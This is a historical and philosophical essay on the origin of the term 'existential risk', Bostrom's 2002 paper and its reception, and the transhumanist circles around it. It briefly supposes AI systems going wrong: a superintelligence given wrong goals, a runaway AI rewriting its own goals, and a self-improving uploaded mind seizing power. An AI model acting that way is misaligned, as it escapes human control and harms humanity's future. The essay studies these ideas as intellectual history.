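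Bostrom had read some of the literature on nuclear strategy. He cites Robert Kennedy's memoir of the Cuban missile crisis and *The Strategy of Conflict* by the economist Thomas Schelling, from which he takes the idea of a "threat that leaves something to chance". He doesn't cite Bundy, and no known document connects him with either phrase. He could easily have seen "existential threat" in a newspaper, but there is rarely a record of such reading.

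### Bostrom's own words in 2000

Subscribers to the Extropians' mailing list were discussing human extinction before they had Bostrom's term for it. In a July 1999 message, *The Extinction Challenge*, Billy Brown invited them to propose an "extinction event" that would finish off a civilisation at least as intelligent and diverse as present-day humanity. Brown promised to answer each proposal by explaining how the civilisation could survive and rebuild. He barred any scenario in which everyone makes "exactly the same idiotic mistake at the same time". The challenge covers any cause and separates extinction from disasters that allow recovery, but it does not cover a civilisation that survives but loses most of its future.

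The following summer, in *The World in 2050*, Bostrom (2000) imagined a panel discussion fifty years in the future. His speakers fear microscopic self-replicating machines that feed on organic matter. One says that, without a global surveillance network, a terrorist might already have "eradicated intelligent life from this planet". Another says that things could turn out very well if humanity avoids "doomsday". The first speaker replies that "there is more to lose than ever before", which comes close to the idea of lost potential.

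In the essay, the panel's philosopher jokes that betting markets can't measure the danger because nobody would bet on the destruction of civilisation when the winner could never collect. Bostrom makes the same point about human extinction in the first note of his 2002 paper. He evidently used some of the same material in both, but the essay does not contain the phrase "existential risk".

Bostrom's message to the Extropians mailing list on 14 August 2000, in which he defended the essay, does not use the phrase either. He wrote of "the goo-problem", after "gray goo", the usual nickname for runaway self-replicating machines. He also listed the transhumanist ideas he had wanted to cover, which included "goo", superintelligence and cryonics, but no general term for dangers of this size. Nine months later, he announced a paper on "existential risks" to the same mailing list.

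He may have found the term between those two dates, but the evidence is weak. The essay is fiction with invented speakers, in which an academic term might have been out of place, and the message is a short reply to one reader.

Bostrom was willing to credit the sources of names he borrowed. He divides existential risks into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers, and a note in the 2002 paper traces these words to T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men", in which the world ends "Not with a bang but a whimper", and to the philosopher John Earman's book on general relativity, *Bangs, Crunches, Whimpers, and Shrieks* (1995).

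He names no source for "existential risk" in the text, the notes or the references. He credits a book on physics for a play on words, so he would probably also have credited a scholar from whom he had taken his main term. He would be less likely to credit an everyday expression or something he had heard in conversation. The lack of a citation is therefore stronger evidence against an academic source than against an ordinary one.

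### The existentialist objection

Some critics think Bostrom and his successors should have paid attention to existentialism, whether or not the word came from there. In *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*, Schuster and Woods (2021) write that they have never seen anyone in the field discuss what "existential" means. They think researchers use the word simply to mean that all of human existence is in danger. They find this strange in a field that presents itself as interdisciplinary.

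Schuster and Woods object to Bostrom's remedy as well as his vocabulary. For existentialists, being fragile and mortal is part of what makes a human life meaningful. Martin Heidegger argued in *Being and Time* (1927) that care, for ourselves and for a world we share with others, is part of what we are, and he tied it to our lives being finite. Bostrom hopes for posthuman beings with much longer lives and greater abilities. Schuster and Woods conclude that this would abolish the condition existentialists wanted people to face. For Bostrom, as they put it, "the greatest existential risk is to remain existential". Bostrom's 2002 paper gives them some support, since it counts a permanent failure to reach posthumanity as an existential disaster.

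Existentialists, and philosophers who influenced them, had thought about extinction. In *Fear and Trembling* (1843), Søren Kierkegaard imagined human generations replacing one another like leaves in a forest, always under threat of oblivion. In an essay he drafted in 1873, Friedrich Nietzsche told a fable about clever animals on a distant star who invented knowledge and died when the star cooled.

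Hans Jonas, a former student of Heidegger, came much closer to Bostrom's practical concern. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in German in 1979), he proposed a new moral rule: "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth". Like Schell and McMahan, he argued for protecting humanity's future before Bostrom did. He thought we owe later generations a world fit to live in and the capacity to be responsible for it in turn, but unlike Bostrom, he saw no duty to bring about a vastly better future. Bostrom's references don't include Jonas. If they did, there would be a good case for an existentialist source.

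The obvious reply to Schuster and Woods is that two theories can share an adjective without having anything else in common. Logicians call the symbol for "there is at least one" the existential quantifier, and logic textbooks don't need to discuss Heidegger because of it. The adjective is also centuries older than existentialism. If Bostrom meant it in the plain sense of "concerning existence", as people do when they speak of an existential threat to a country, he had no more reason than a logician to discuss existentialism.

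Schuster and Woods cite one piece of evidence about transhumanists themselves, an informal poll in which Anders Sandberg, later Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, found many "clearly existentialist in outlook". This suggests that they were looking for meaning in their lives, but it doesn't show where Bostrom got the word "existential".

Their better argument would still hold if Bostrom had chosen a different word. Anyone who talks about humanity's lost potential has to assume something about what makes life worth living, and existentialists have long argued about whether mortality is part of it. Bostrom discusses the value of existence only briefly. He mentions Arthur Schopenhauer's view that it would be better not to exist, and says that if this were true, humanity's voluntary extinction would not be a disaster. He then treats the opposite view, that being alive is no worse than not existing,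 as an implicit assumption of his definition.

### What a failed search proves

The subject index of Extropians for August 2000 lists 1,633 messages, and none has "existential" in its title. The titles that mention risk concern soy and the activist Jeremy Rifkin's campaign against genetically modified organisms. The absence of the phrase from the titles is weak evidence that nobody used it that month, because a search of titles would miss it in the text of a message. Bostrom's remark about the goo-problem, for example, is in a thread called "The World in 2050: an essay", which gives no hint that it discusses the end of intelligent life.

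The archive also has large gaps. The list began in 1991, and its subscribers agreed to keep the early discussions private, so most messages from before 1998 are missing from the public record. For a time, one site that hosted the later messages blocked search engines. The dates need checking too, because some senders' computers had faulty clocks. The index for August 2000 lists messages dated from July 1996 to February 2036.

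Searching printed books causes different problems. In one online scan of *Dynamics of Faith*, the software turned "danger" into "dangex" and "not" into ":g9t", and a similar error in the word "existential" would hide the phrase from a search. Later printings can make a use look more recent than it is. The extract from Tillich's *Systematic Theology*, for example, is dated 1975, but the volume first came out in 1957. Modern commentary can make the phrase look older than it is. Historians now describe Samuel Butler's 1863 article about intelligent machines as a warning of existential risk, though Butler didn't use the phrase himself.

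Dictionaries can also lag behind usage. Word Spy's online entry for *x risk* gives 2007 as the earliest date for the abbreviation. But its example is a headline, and a headline writer is unlikely to use an abbreviation that readers have never seen.

Bostrom was probably not the first person to put the two words together, given how close Tillich had come more than forty years earlier. The most likely places to find an earlier example are studies of Tillich and Kierkegaard, newspapers and the business press. It is more plausible that Bostrom was the first to use the phrase for a threat to humanity's whole future. The most likely source of an earlier use in that sense is Leslie's 1996 book. Bostrom, who knew the book well and calls it "excellent", credits it with discussing several of his extinction scenarios but not with the term.

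## What the founding paper of 2002 says

Bostrom defined "existential risk" in 2002 in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, though he may not have coined the term. He sets probability aside and sorts risks into a six-cell grid by scope (how many people are in danger) and intensity (how badly each would suffer).

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | X |
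| Local | Recession in a country | Genocide |
| Personal | Stolen car | Death |

The copy on Bostrom's website lists a fatal car crash where the journal version lists death. An endurable harm may be enormous, but its victims can recover from it or learn to cope. Bostrom counts death as a terminal harm, but also a life sentence, severe brain injury and permanent enslavement. The X marks the existential risks.

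### The definition

Below the grid, Bostrom defines an existential risk as the risk of a disaster that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, pointed out that the 2002 paper contains more than one definition of the term. The grid and the wording give different results in some cases, such as ageing. Ageing kills everyone now alive and will presumably kill their descendants, so it is both global and terminal on a literal reading of the grid. But it doesn't annihilate intelligent life, because each generation replaces the one before.

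The result is reversed for a world in which people live contentedly at today's level of technology forever. In the grid, a harm short of death is terminal only if it stops people from living "the sort of life they aspire to", and these people already live that way. But if humanity could have achieved far more, it has lost most of its potential. Bostrom discusses such a world later in the paper and counts it as a disaster, following the definition's wording rather than the grid.

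Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, uses an example to show a problem with the wording. In it, a totalitarian regime takes over the world and will almost certainly last until humanity dies out, but there is a 1% chance that somebody will overthrow it. If humanity's potential means the best future that is still possible, the takeover has not reduced it at all. Yet anyone who fears an eternal tyranny would fear this one nearly as much. Greaves concludes that it is better to use expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each multiplied by its probability. Expected value falls steeply when the regime takes power.

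### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom sorted existential disasters into four classes according to how they end. A bang is the sudden extinction of intelligent life through an accident or a deliberate act. He listed eleven bangs, ranked roughly from most to least probable as a basis for discussion. The first was the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, in which someone releases self-replicating robots that consume the biosphere. He thought such a weapon would be easier to build than a defence against it, so everyone would be vulnerable for a time. Nuclear war was second, a badly programmed superintelligence fourth, a genetically engineered pathogen fifth, asteroids tenth and runaway global warming last. He left out supervolcanoes because he thought them too unlikely to kill everyone.

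In a crunch, people survive but humanity never becomes posthuman. A religious or ecological movement could cause this by taking over the world, halting technological progress, and using surveillance or mind control to make revolt impossible. Or civilisation might collapse after using up the coal, oil and minerals that are easiest to reach, leaving the survivors too little to rebuild with. Bostrom also listed "dysgenic" pressures, a supposed decline in inherited intelligence, among the crunches, though he expected other developments to make them irrelevant.

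A shriek is a posthuman future that contains only a small part of what would have been possible and desirable. As an example, Bostrom imagines that scientists copy a human mind onto a computer. The copy makes itself more intelligent, uses that intelligence to improve itself again, and soon has more power than everyone else. If it is selfish, it may stop others from doing the same, and the whole future will then reflect one person's preferences.

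In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises but slowly loses what made it valuable. Bostrom sets out his main example in eleven steps in an appendix. Human evolution is slow because a human generation takes at least about fifteen years, but minds running on computers could copy themselves almost instantly. Some of these minds, which he calls hobbyists, would spend part of their resources on play and other activities that bring no competitive advantage. Others would put everything into growth and gradually crowd the hobbyists out. The eventual winners might do nothing that we would value, and might not even be conscious. Well-enforced property rights could keep the hobbyists from dying out, but not from shrinking to a tiny minority. He thought the only escape might be a single authority able to coordinate everyone, which could be a democratic world government.

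One cause can produce different classes of disaster. A superintelligence with the wrong goals causes a bang if it kills everyone and a shriek if it rules over a stunted posthuman world. An eternal tyranny is a crunch if it begins before humanity becomes posthuman and a shriek if it begins afterwards.

The four classes also don't cover every existential disaster. In de Grainville's novel of 1805, humanity gradually dies out through infertility. That would be an existential disaster by Bostrom's definition, but it is too slow to be a bang, and it isn't a crunch because no humans survive. Nor is it a shriek or a whimper, since both require a posthuman society. Bostrom mentions a gradual loss of fertility only to dismiss it as too unlikely.

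### The place of posthumanity

In a note, Bostrom defines posthumanity as a society of "technologically highly enhanced beings" with much greater physical and intellectual capacities and much longer lives. He says we might one day become such beings. He needs this idea to define crunches, shrieks and whimpers, but not bangs.

It follows that a society that stays at today's level forever has suffered a crunch, however peaceful and fair it is. Bostrom accepts this, and counts "technological arrest", in which becoming posthuman proves too difficult, as one of his crunches. He also argues that we shouldn't blame technology for creating existential risks, because without it we would have no chance of avoiding an existential disaster. That last claim is true by definition, since a humanity without advanced technology could never become posthuman, so it isn't evidence of how dangerous a simple life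 would be.

Cremer and Kemp object that this puts a nuclear war that soon kills everyone in the same category as a future in which people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. They expect that many people would find it strange to treat the two as morally equivalent. They describe the original definition as the failure to reach "technological maturity", but that term comes from Bostrom's later paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), where it replaced "posthumanity" in the definitions of the classes.

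The anachronism doesn't weaken their point, because the 2002 classes produce the same result. Two outcomes in the same category need not be equally bad. Death and a life sentence, for example, share a cell of the grid, though many people would prefer the life sentence. But anyone who uses the category to make decisions, as Bostrom recommends, will treat the two futures alike. This mattered little in 2002, since he thought crunches much less likely than bangs and advised readers not to let crunches dominate their thinking.

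The definition itself doesn't mention posthumanity, so a reader can accept it and still disagree about what humanity's potential is. For example, if the best possible future is a just society of ordinary people, a permanent caste system is an existential disaster, but a permanent lack of new technology may not be.

### Four hard cases

Before the first test of an atomic bomb in 1945, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have. Bostrom nevertheless calls the test the first human-made existential risk, because a risk in his sense depends on what people know at the time. In his 2013 paper, he gives the simpler example of an empty cave, which is unsafe to enter if you can't tell whether there is a hungry lion inside. On this view, people can sometimes remove an existential risk just by learning more.

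According to Bostrom, a nuclear war between India and Pakistan is not an existential risk, because it would not permanently destroy humanity's potential, though it could be a terminal risk for the cities attacked. He is less strict about a war between the United States and Russia, which he says qualifies because we can't be sure humanity would survive it. But we can't be completely sure of that with the smaller war either, since it might draw in other countries. He must have thought the probability too low to count, but he doesn't say how high it would have to be.

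The third case is that we live in a computer simulation and whoever runs it will switch it off. Bostrom ranks this third among the bangs, above superintelligence. He admits that some readers will find it frivolous to list this beside nuclear war, but says it would be dishonest to leave it out until somebody refutes the argument for it. The scenario fits his definition of existential risk less well than he suggests. He has in mind simulations that an advanced civilisation runs of its own past. If our simulators are descendants of the original humans, then intelligent life from the original Earth has already become posthuman and would survive the shutdown, even though everyone we know would die.

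In the last case, humanity becomes posthuman smoothly and safely, but only after eighty years, when nearly everyone alive at the start has died. Bostrom points out that this would be a shriek for anyone who thinks a desirable future has to include as many as possible of the people alive now, though most people would call it a success. In a note he adds that, on this view, the 150,000 daily deaths are part of a possible existential disaster that has already begun. He says that whether to accept the view involves a deep problem about value, which he does not try to solve.

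If the loss of people alive today counts as part of the disaster, there is a strong reason to develop new technology quickly, even at some risk. If it doesn't, humanity can wait decades to make that technology safer.

### Why these risks need their own category

People have learned to manage earthquakes, epidemics and car accidents by suffering them repeatedly and improving their defences. Bostrom's main reason for treating existential risks separately is that this method can't work when humanity can't recover from the first failure. Somebody has to foresee the danger and pay to prevent it. He adds that institutions, moral norms and even our sense of fear developed in response to other kinds of danger, so we may not take this kind seriously enough.

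He qualified this in a note. Small meteors hit the Earth fairly often, which helps scientists estimate how often a large one will. But he thought most of the serious risks on his list had no such precedent.

His second reason, drawn from economics, is that reducing existential risk is a global public good, which means it benefits everyone in the world, including those who don't pay for it. If one country builds a system to deflect asteroids, every other country is safer too, so each has an incentive to wait for another to build it. Markets and governments will therefore tend to provide too little protection. This is a good argument for international cooperation, but it isn't specific to existential risk, because it applies equally to preventing an ordinary pandemic.

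The third, more distinctive reason is that the harm from an existential disaster is many times greater if we count the welfare of future generations. How much greater depends on whether we give future benefits less weight than present ones. Victims of an endurable disaster can leave descendants who recover, whereas an existential disaster affects every later generation. Bostrom considers even the world wars and the Black Death "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" for humanity as a whole.

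Bostrom found it surprising that scholars had done so little systematic work on existential risk, and claimed that they had written more about the dung fly. He suggested that they had neglected it because it was too speculative, covered too many disciplines and was depressing to think about.

### How likely is a disaster?

Bostrom describes the direct way to estimate the total risk as assigning a probability to each possible disaster and subtracting the sum from one to get the chance of success. Strictly, this works only if no two of the disasters can both happen. With two independent dangers of 50% each, the method would give a zero chance of success, but humanity would actually have a 25% chance of escaping both.

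Since most of these probabilities are guesses, he also looks for indirect evidence that does not depend on the details of future technology, such as the fact that astronomers have seen no sign of life elsewhere. At least one step between a lifeless planet and a civilisation that spreads visibly through space must therefore be extremely improbable. The economist Robin Hanson called this step the Great Filter. It may lie in our past, perhaps at the origin of life or of complex cells, in which case we have already been lucky. If it lies in our future, nearly every civilisation that reaches our level destroys itself or stops developing.

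What biologists know about evolution is consistent with a filter in the past, so Bostrom drew no firm conclusion. But he thought that finding traces of life that had arisen independently on another planet would be bad news, because it would show that the early steps are not so hard and make it more likely that the filter is still ahead. Complex life would be worse than simple life, because it would rule out more of the early steps as the filter.

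His simulation argument also supplies indirect evidence. He argues that anyone who doesn't believe we live in a simulation must accept either that we are almost certain never to become posthuman, or that almost no posthuman civilisation contains people who run large numbers of simulations of their ancestors. The argument doesn't establish which, so it makes an existential disaster more probable only for people who find it hard to believe that posthumans would lack the interest or the freedom to run such simulations.

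Bostrom also suspected a "good-story bias", in which people judge which futures are realistic partly from films and novels. A film in which everyone suddenly dies is not much fun to watch, so people may find an invasion by robots that heroes can defeat more plausible than sudden extinction. He drew only tentative conclusions from this because the psychological evidence was mixed. Most drivers think they are safer than average, which suggests overconfidence, but in one survey the public overestimated a wide range of common health risks.

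Bostrom writes that it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He calls this a subjective opinion and shows no calculation for it.

The figure is also hard to interpret because he gives no time limit. If the risk were the same every year, a 25% chance of disaster within a century would mean about 0.29% a year, while the same chance over a thousand years would mean about 0.03%. The estimate also includes crunches, shrieks and whimpers, not just extinction.

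People often list Bostrom's 2002 estimate beside others that measure different things. In a later survey, Bostrom (2009) cites Leslie's 30% over five centuries alongside Martin Rees's view that our odds of surviving this century are no better than 50%. According to Beard and Torres, Rees was talking about the survival of civilisation, which could collapse without humanity going extinct. By 2013 Bostrom described estimates of 10 to 20% for this century as fairly typical. These don't necessarily imply a lower overall risk than his 2002 estimate, since they cover only this century.

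Bostrom says that even a probability of existential catastrophe of about 1% would deserve serious attention, given what is at stake. He is more confident that most of the danger comes from new technologies than he is about the exact probability. Humanity has survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years but has no comparable record with technologies it has only just begun to develop.

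### Maxipok

Because the stakes are so large, Bostrom proposes a rule he calls maxipok for anyone acting out of concern for humanity as a whole: "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome". An okay outcome is any that avoids existential disaster. The rule is meant to help people set priorities. Bostrom argues that altruists waste effort on projects that make them feel good, and neglect existential risks because those risks are abstract and are not yet hurting anyone.

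Maxipok sounds like maximin, an older rule of choosing the action with the best worst case, but the two can lead to opposite choices. Suppose a government can spend its money on preventing pandemics, which would reduce the chance of extinction from 20% to 10%, or on festivals, which would leave it at 20%. The worst case under either policy includes extinction, but dying out after years of festivals is better than dying out after years of thrift, so under maximin the government should fund the festivals. Under maxipok it should fund prevention, because that raises the chance of an okay outcome from 80% to 90%.

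Better policy can't remove the problem with maximin, because some risk of extinction will always remain. Bostrom's example is a change in the state of empty space that begins in a remote galaxy and destroys everything it reaches. Nobody could stop it, so someone who followed maximin would always have to plan for the end of the world.

Maxipok does not distinguish between better and worse okay outcomes. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) shows how this can lead to bad advice. Suppose a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but would make the future 5% less valuable by locking in more authoritarian control. If the future without that government is worth 100, the 1% risk lowers its expected value to 99. With the government, the expected value is only 95. Under Maxipok, the government should still be created, because a 5% loss is not drastic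 enough to count as an existential disaster.

This example shows that maxipok fails as a strict rule. But Bostrom offered it only as a rule of thumb, and wrote that there are clearly other moral aims besides preventing global disaster. Whether it is a good rule of thumb depends on how often such cases arise. In a remark quoted in *Beyond Existential Risk*, he says the concept of existential risk is most useful if the likely futures are either very good or very bad, and less useful if many fall in between.

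### Does the paper assume total utilitarianism?

Beard and Torres write that the perspective Bostrom presents in the literature rests on total utilitarianism and transhumanism. Cremer and Kemp say much the same of the field's dominant approach. Beard and Torres are right about transhumanism in the 2002 paper, because Bostrom defines three of the four classes of existential risk by reference to posthumanity, but their claim about total utilitarianism is harder to support.

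Bostrom doesn't mention utilitarianism in the paper, though two passages suggest it. He calls past disasters mere ripples partly because they did not much change "the total amount of human suffering or happiness", and he bases maxipok on the enormous "negative utility" of an existential disaster. But economists and decision theorists of many moral views use the word "utility", and he also calls past disasters ripples because they did not settle humanity's long-term fate.

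Other passages point away from total utilitarianism. Bostrom leaves open how much to discount future benefits, whereas a total utilitarian gives a happy life the same weight whenever it occurs. He also leaves open what makes a future desirable, and says that we can't identify shrieks without knowing this. The clearest evidence is that he treats the eighty-year delay as an unsolved problem. The delay would hardly trouble a total utilitarian, who cares no more about existing people than about people who might exist later, and for whom eighty years is a tiny part of a very long future.

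Total utilitarianism also doesn't explain why stagnation is a disaster. A society that stayed at today's level for a billion years would contain a vast amount of happiness, possibly more than a posthuman society that lasted a thousand years. To rank the posthuman future higher, a total utilitarian would also have to predict how long it would last, how many would live in it and how happy they would be.

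Much of the argument does not depend on a theory of this kind. A 1% chance of a disaster that would kill all six billion people then alive amounts, on average, to 60 million deaths, which is reason enough to study it. But prevention becomes a dominant aim, as Bostrom wanted, only if the lost future counts for a great deal. Total utilitarianism implies that it does, and so do the other values Parfit had appealed to. Greaves likewise says that adding up everyone's wellbeing leads quite naturally to the conclusion that early extinction would be very bad, but that other moral views may also support this conclusion.

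The description fits Bostrom's later papers better. According to Beard and Torres, he estimated in 2003 that 10²³ biological humans per century could live in our supercluster of galaxies. *Beyond Existential Risk* recounts his conclusion that minimising existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for utilitarians who want the greatest total wellbeing. The 2002 paper contains no such estimate. In 2013 Bostrom explicitly made the simplifying assumption that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. Readers who know all three papers can easily assume that the first contains the arithmetic of the later two.

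### What was new

In his 2009 survey, Bostrom says the 2002 paper introduced the concept. Beard and Torres credit the paper with two advances. They say Bostrom considered dangers together, when earlier writers had mostly studied particular ones, and that he worried about lost potential instead of the extinction and collapse that had concerned those writers. The first advance is smaller than they suggest, since Asimov and Leslie had already written books covering many different dangers.

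Bostrom took many of his ideas from earlier writers, whom he cites. The self-replicating robots come from the engineer Eric Drexler, the Great Filter from Hanson, and several of the extinction scenarios from Leslie. He refers readers to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the danger of giving a superintelligence the wrong goals. The moral importance of future generations was also an old theme, though the 2002 paper does not cite Parfit, whom Bostrom cites at length in 2013.

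The second advance is real. Bostrom gave a single definition to extinction, permanent collapse, eternal tyranny and the slow loss of everything valuable, on the grounds that each would ruin the whole future. Haldane had seen around 1930 that humanity might survive a collapse and never recover, but he had not treated this as one case of a general category. The four classes, maxipok and the idea that a society could suffer an existential disaster merely by stagnating were also new. Two of the more unusual scenarios, the shutdown of a simulation and the evolutionary whimper, came from papers Bostrom was working on at the time.

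He also named a policy, "differential technological development", of speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. He thought that nobody could permanently ban a profitable technology, but that governments could delay its spread with treaties or, as a last resort, force. People could still influence the order in which technologies arrive. In biology, for instance, the policy would mean funding vaccines and sensors while delaying work on weapons. He also wanted superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, because a superintelligence could help build defences against self-replicating robots, while the robots would do little to make a superintelligence safer.

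## The people and meetings behind the paper

### From a talk to a journal article

Bostrom gave the earliest known version of his paper as a talk at a weekend gathering of the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto, California, on 20–22 April 2001. Eric Drexler, whose self-replicating robots come first in Bostrom's list of bangs, had founded the institute. The talk's title is known from a one-line notice by the Future of Humanity Institute, *Bangs, Whimpers, Shrieks, and Crunches* (2015), which has the subtitle "How Things Could Go Horribly Wrong". Bostrom evidently had names for his four classes of disaster by then, but the title doesn't include "existential risk".

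The term does appear in a conference programme from the same weekend. On 22 April, Prengel (2001) sent the Extropians' mailing list the programme for a German Transhumanist Association conference, in *Transvision 2001, June 22-24, Berlin*. In his abstract, Bostrom promised to classify "existential risks and threats" that could harm human civilisation "for all time to come". This is the earliest known dated use of the term in his sense. He may have written the abstract before he spoke in Palo Alto, because Prengel had asked for abstracts in January, in *Transvision 2001*, and hoped to have a final programme by the end of March.

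In the abstract, Bostrom writes of "existential threats", the older and more common phrase, as well as "existential risks". He may not have based his term on the older phrase, but ordinary English now looks like a likelier source for "existential" than Tillich or Heidegger.

On 12 May Bostrom told the Extropians that he had "a presentable version" of the Foresight paper, and added a spoiler warning for anyone going to Berlin. He announced it the same month on Foresight's news site, under the title *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*. He asked for comments, wondered whether it might become a Foresight white paper, and described its subject as "what I call 'existential risks'". That wording is closer to a claim of authorship than anything in the paper, and he wrote it at the time rather than years later. But, like "I shall call these existential risks" in the paper, it doesn't rule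 out that the phrase already existed.

Bostrom's sense of the term therefore dates from April 2001 at the latest. Some subscribers' computers had faulty clocks, but the April message can be at most a few weeks later than its stated date, because the archiving software generated the pages for the April and May messages on 28 May 2001.

It is harder to say how much earlier Bostrom had the term. He did not use it when he wrote to the Extropians about "the goo-problem" in August 2000, but that is very weak evidence that he had not yet thought of it. He also did not use it when he answered questions about runaway nanotechnology and weapons of mass destruction in Nanotechnology Now's *Nick Bostrom interview* (2001), published that December, seven months after he had announced a paper on existential risks.

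Bostrom was still revising the paper after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In one passage he recommends spending a larger share of defence budgets on counter-terrorism, civil defence, disease monitoring and stocks of antidotes. He says in a note that he wrote this before the attacks, and that American priorities had since moved in the direction he wanted. The note doesn't cover his argument elsewhere that a coalition of states might have to use force against a country that refuses to regulate dangerous nanotechnology. Nothing in the paper shows whether he wrote that argument before or after the attacks, though a reader could take it for a response to them.

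Bostrom's article came out in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* on 1 March 2002, according to Oxford University's record of it. By then the text had been on his website for more than nine months.

### How the wording changed

Bostrom wrote three abstracts for the paper in less than a year, and what he counted as an existential risk changed slightly each time.

| Version | What the risks could do |
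|---|---|
| April 2001 | "adversely affect the course of human civilization for all time to come" |
| May 2001 | "endanger the survival of intelligent life", or ruin the potential of human civilisation forever |
| March 2002 | "cause our extinction or destroy the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life" |

The April wording is much too broad. If a fire destroyed the only copy of a great poem, civilisation would be slightly worse forever, but nobody would call that an existential disaster. By May, Bostrom had divided the idea into the two parts it still has: the end of intelligent life and the ruin of its potential.

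Between May and publication he replaced the potential of "human civilization" with that of "Earth-originating intelligent life". The change matters if other intelligent beings, such as machines, one day replace humans, because a splendid civilisation of machines might fulfil the potential of intelligent life from Earth even after human civilisation had ended. He also changed "disastrously wrong" to "terminally wrong", which matches the "terminal" column of his grid.

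The published abstract mentions "well-known threats such as nuclear holocaust" before it turns to new technologies. In April and May, Bostrom had named only nanotechnology and machine intelligence. He may still have discussed nuclear war in the May draft, since he wrote in its abstract that some of the threats were "relatively well known". But the order in which he named the threats suggests he came to the subject through technologies that did not yet exist, whereas Russell, Schell and Sagan came to it through nuclear weapons.

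### The Foresight Institute

*Drexler Warns Terror Symposium* (Small Times, December 2001) described the Foresight Institute as a nonprofit educational organisation that helps society prepare for advanced technologies. The institute's main subject was molecular nanotechnology, the proposed building of machines and materials atom by atom. Drexler had made the idea famous in *Engines of Creation* (1986), which Bostrom's reference list dates to 1985.

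*Engines of Creation* was a hopeful book that also gave a serious warning, and Bostrom cites it for the danger of self-replicating robots and for several points about controlling them. Governments can watch for nuclear weapons programmes because these need rare materials and large plants, but a nanotechnology weapon might need neither. Drexler's proposed defences included "active shields", a kind of immune system for the planet, and sealed laboratories where people could use the technology but not take it out. Much of Bostrom's first and most probable bang was therefore familiar to a Foresight audience before he spoke.

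Members had also discussed AI. Eleven months before Bostrom's talk, the Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) included a session by Peter Voss on "Assessing the Risks of Run-Away AI". Voss asked participants to assume that human-level AI was possible and likely to arrive within 5 to 30 years, by design or by accident. Such a system could redesign itself to become more intelligent, and could also rewrite its main goals.

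The gatherings were small and fairly expensive. For one in September 2000, the Foresight Institute (2000) expected "150 of those most able to look unblinkingly at what's coming". For the April 2001 meeting, the Foresight Institute (2001) charged $395 to $595, depending on how early people registered, and also required newcomers to join as Senior Associates, a class of donor. Grigg (2000), in *a coming gathering of Senior Associates at the Foresight Institute*, complained cheerfully to the Extropians that he missed "all the cool stuff by being poor and living in Alaska". The notice he forwarded listed people coming in May 2000, including Drexler, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and Bill Joy, who had published his warning in *WIRED* the month before.

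According to the Foresight Institute's programme (2001), Drexler opened both full days in April 2001 with a talk on nanotechnology and computing. Other speakers, called "Provocateurs", then raised topics for participants to debate in groups of up to ten. Bostrom spoke at a special interest group, a smaller session for members who shared a particular concern. The programme lists three such groups, one run by the Singularity Institute, which worked on AI, and two late-night ones called SingularityWatch. Members used "singularity" to mean the point at which machines more intelligent than people make the future very hard to predict. The programme doesn't list Bostrom's session, so he may have spoken in one of these groups or in another arranged too late to print.

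Foresight's official advice dealt more with accidents than with attacks. In an appeal to the Foresight community after September 11, reproduced in Kurzweil Library's *Nanotechnology*, the writer admitted that the institute's safety guidelines "primarily address accidents" and called for work to begin on the harder problem of deliberate abuse. Bostrom had drawn attention to destructive uses four months earlier. He cites three sources for the view that malice is a greater danger than accident: *Engines of Creation*, a paper by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, and one of Foresight's own background papers.

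Members sometimes felt outsiders would not listen. One session in the Foresight Institute's *Special Interest Group (SIG) Meetings* (2002) was about why the public outside Foresight was "hostile to discussing or preparing for" the effects of nanotechnology. Bostrom thought scholars had neglected existential risk because it seemed too speculative, so Foresight was an unusually receptive place for him to try out a paper.

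### The mailing list and Berlin

The Extropians' list was a cheaper way to meet many of the same people. Anyone with an email account could read about a Foresight gathering that they couldn't afford to attend. Robert Bradbury, who wrote to the list, also contributed to Foresight Institute's *New* (2001), the page of news items that carried Bostrom's announcement. He complained there that a British defence ministry report on nanotechnology had missed "the possibility of nanobots" entirely. Another contributor, Mark Gubrud, is one of the people Bostrom thanks in the paper.

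The Extropy Institute, which Max More had co-founded, ran the list and was planning its own conference in San Jose for the week before Berlin. Its organisers wanted people to think harder about "the more plausible perils of progress". Subscribers to the list had also debated extinction directly, as in Billy Brown's challenge of 1999. The Extropians therefore considered the dangers of technology as well as its benefits, contrary to the common picture of them, though a conference slogan doesn't show how much time they gave to the dangers.

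In Berlin, Bostrom was the only one of nine listed speakers whose subject was a danger to humanity as a whole. Two of the others planned to speak about ageing, one about building a German facility for freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, and Anders Sandberg about the right to modify one's own body. One speaker described ageing as the greatest obstacle transhumanists faced. Transhumanists gave Bostrom a chance to speak about extinction, but judging by this programme, it was not yet one of their main concerns in Europe. The programme lists his talk once as "On Extinction Probability of Humanity" and once as "How Things Could Go Horribly Wrong", and neither title contains his new term.

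### The journal

The *Journal of Evolution and Technology* began as the *Journal of Transhumanism*. Bostrom uses the old name in his reference list when he cites a 1998 article by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and the web address he gives for it is on the site that later published his own paper.

Bostrom had close ties to the movement the journal served. He co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, and told Nanotechnology Now that he agreed with the tenets of transhumanism, having "played a part in formulating them". This doesn't show that he also founded the journal, as some people infer. That would need separate evidence, such as an early masthead or an editorial. Oxford's record of the paper doesn't help, because the university added it in 2008 and it lists the publisher as the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which did not exist until 2004.

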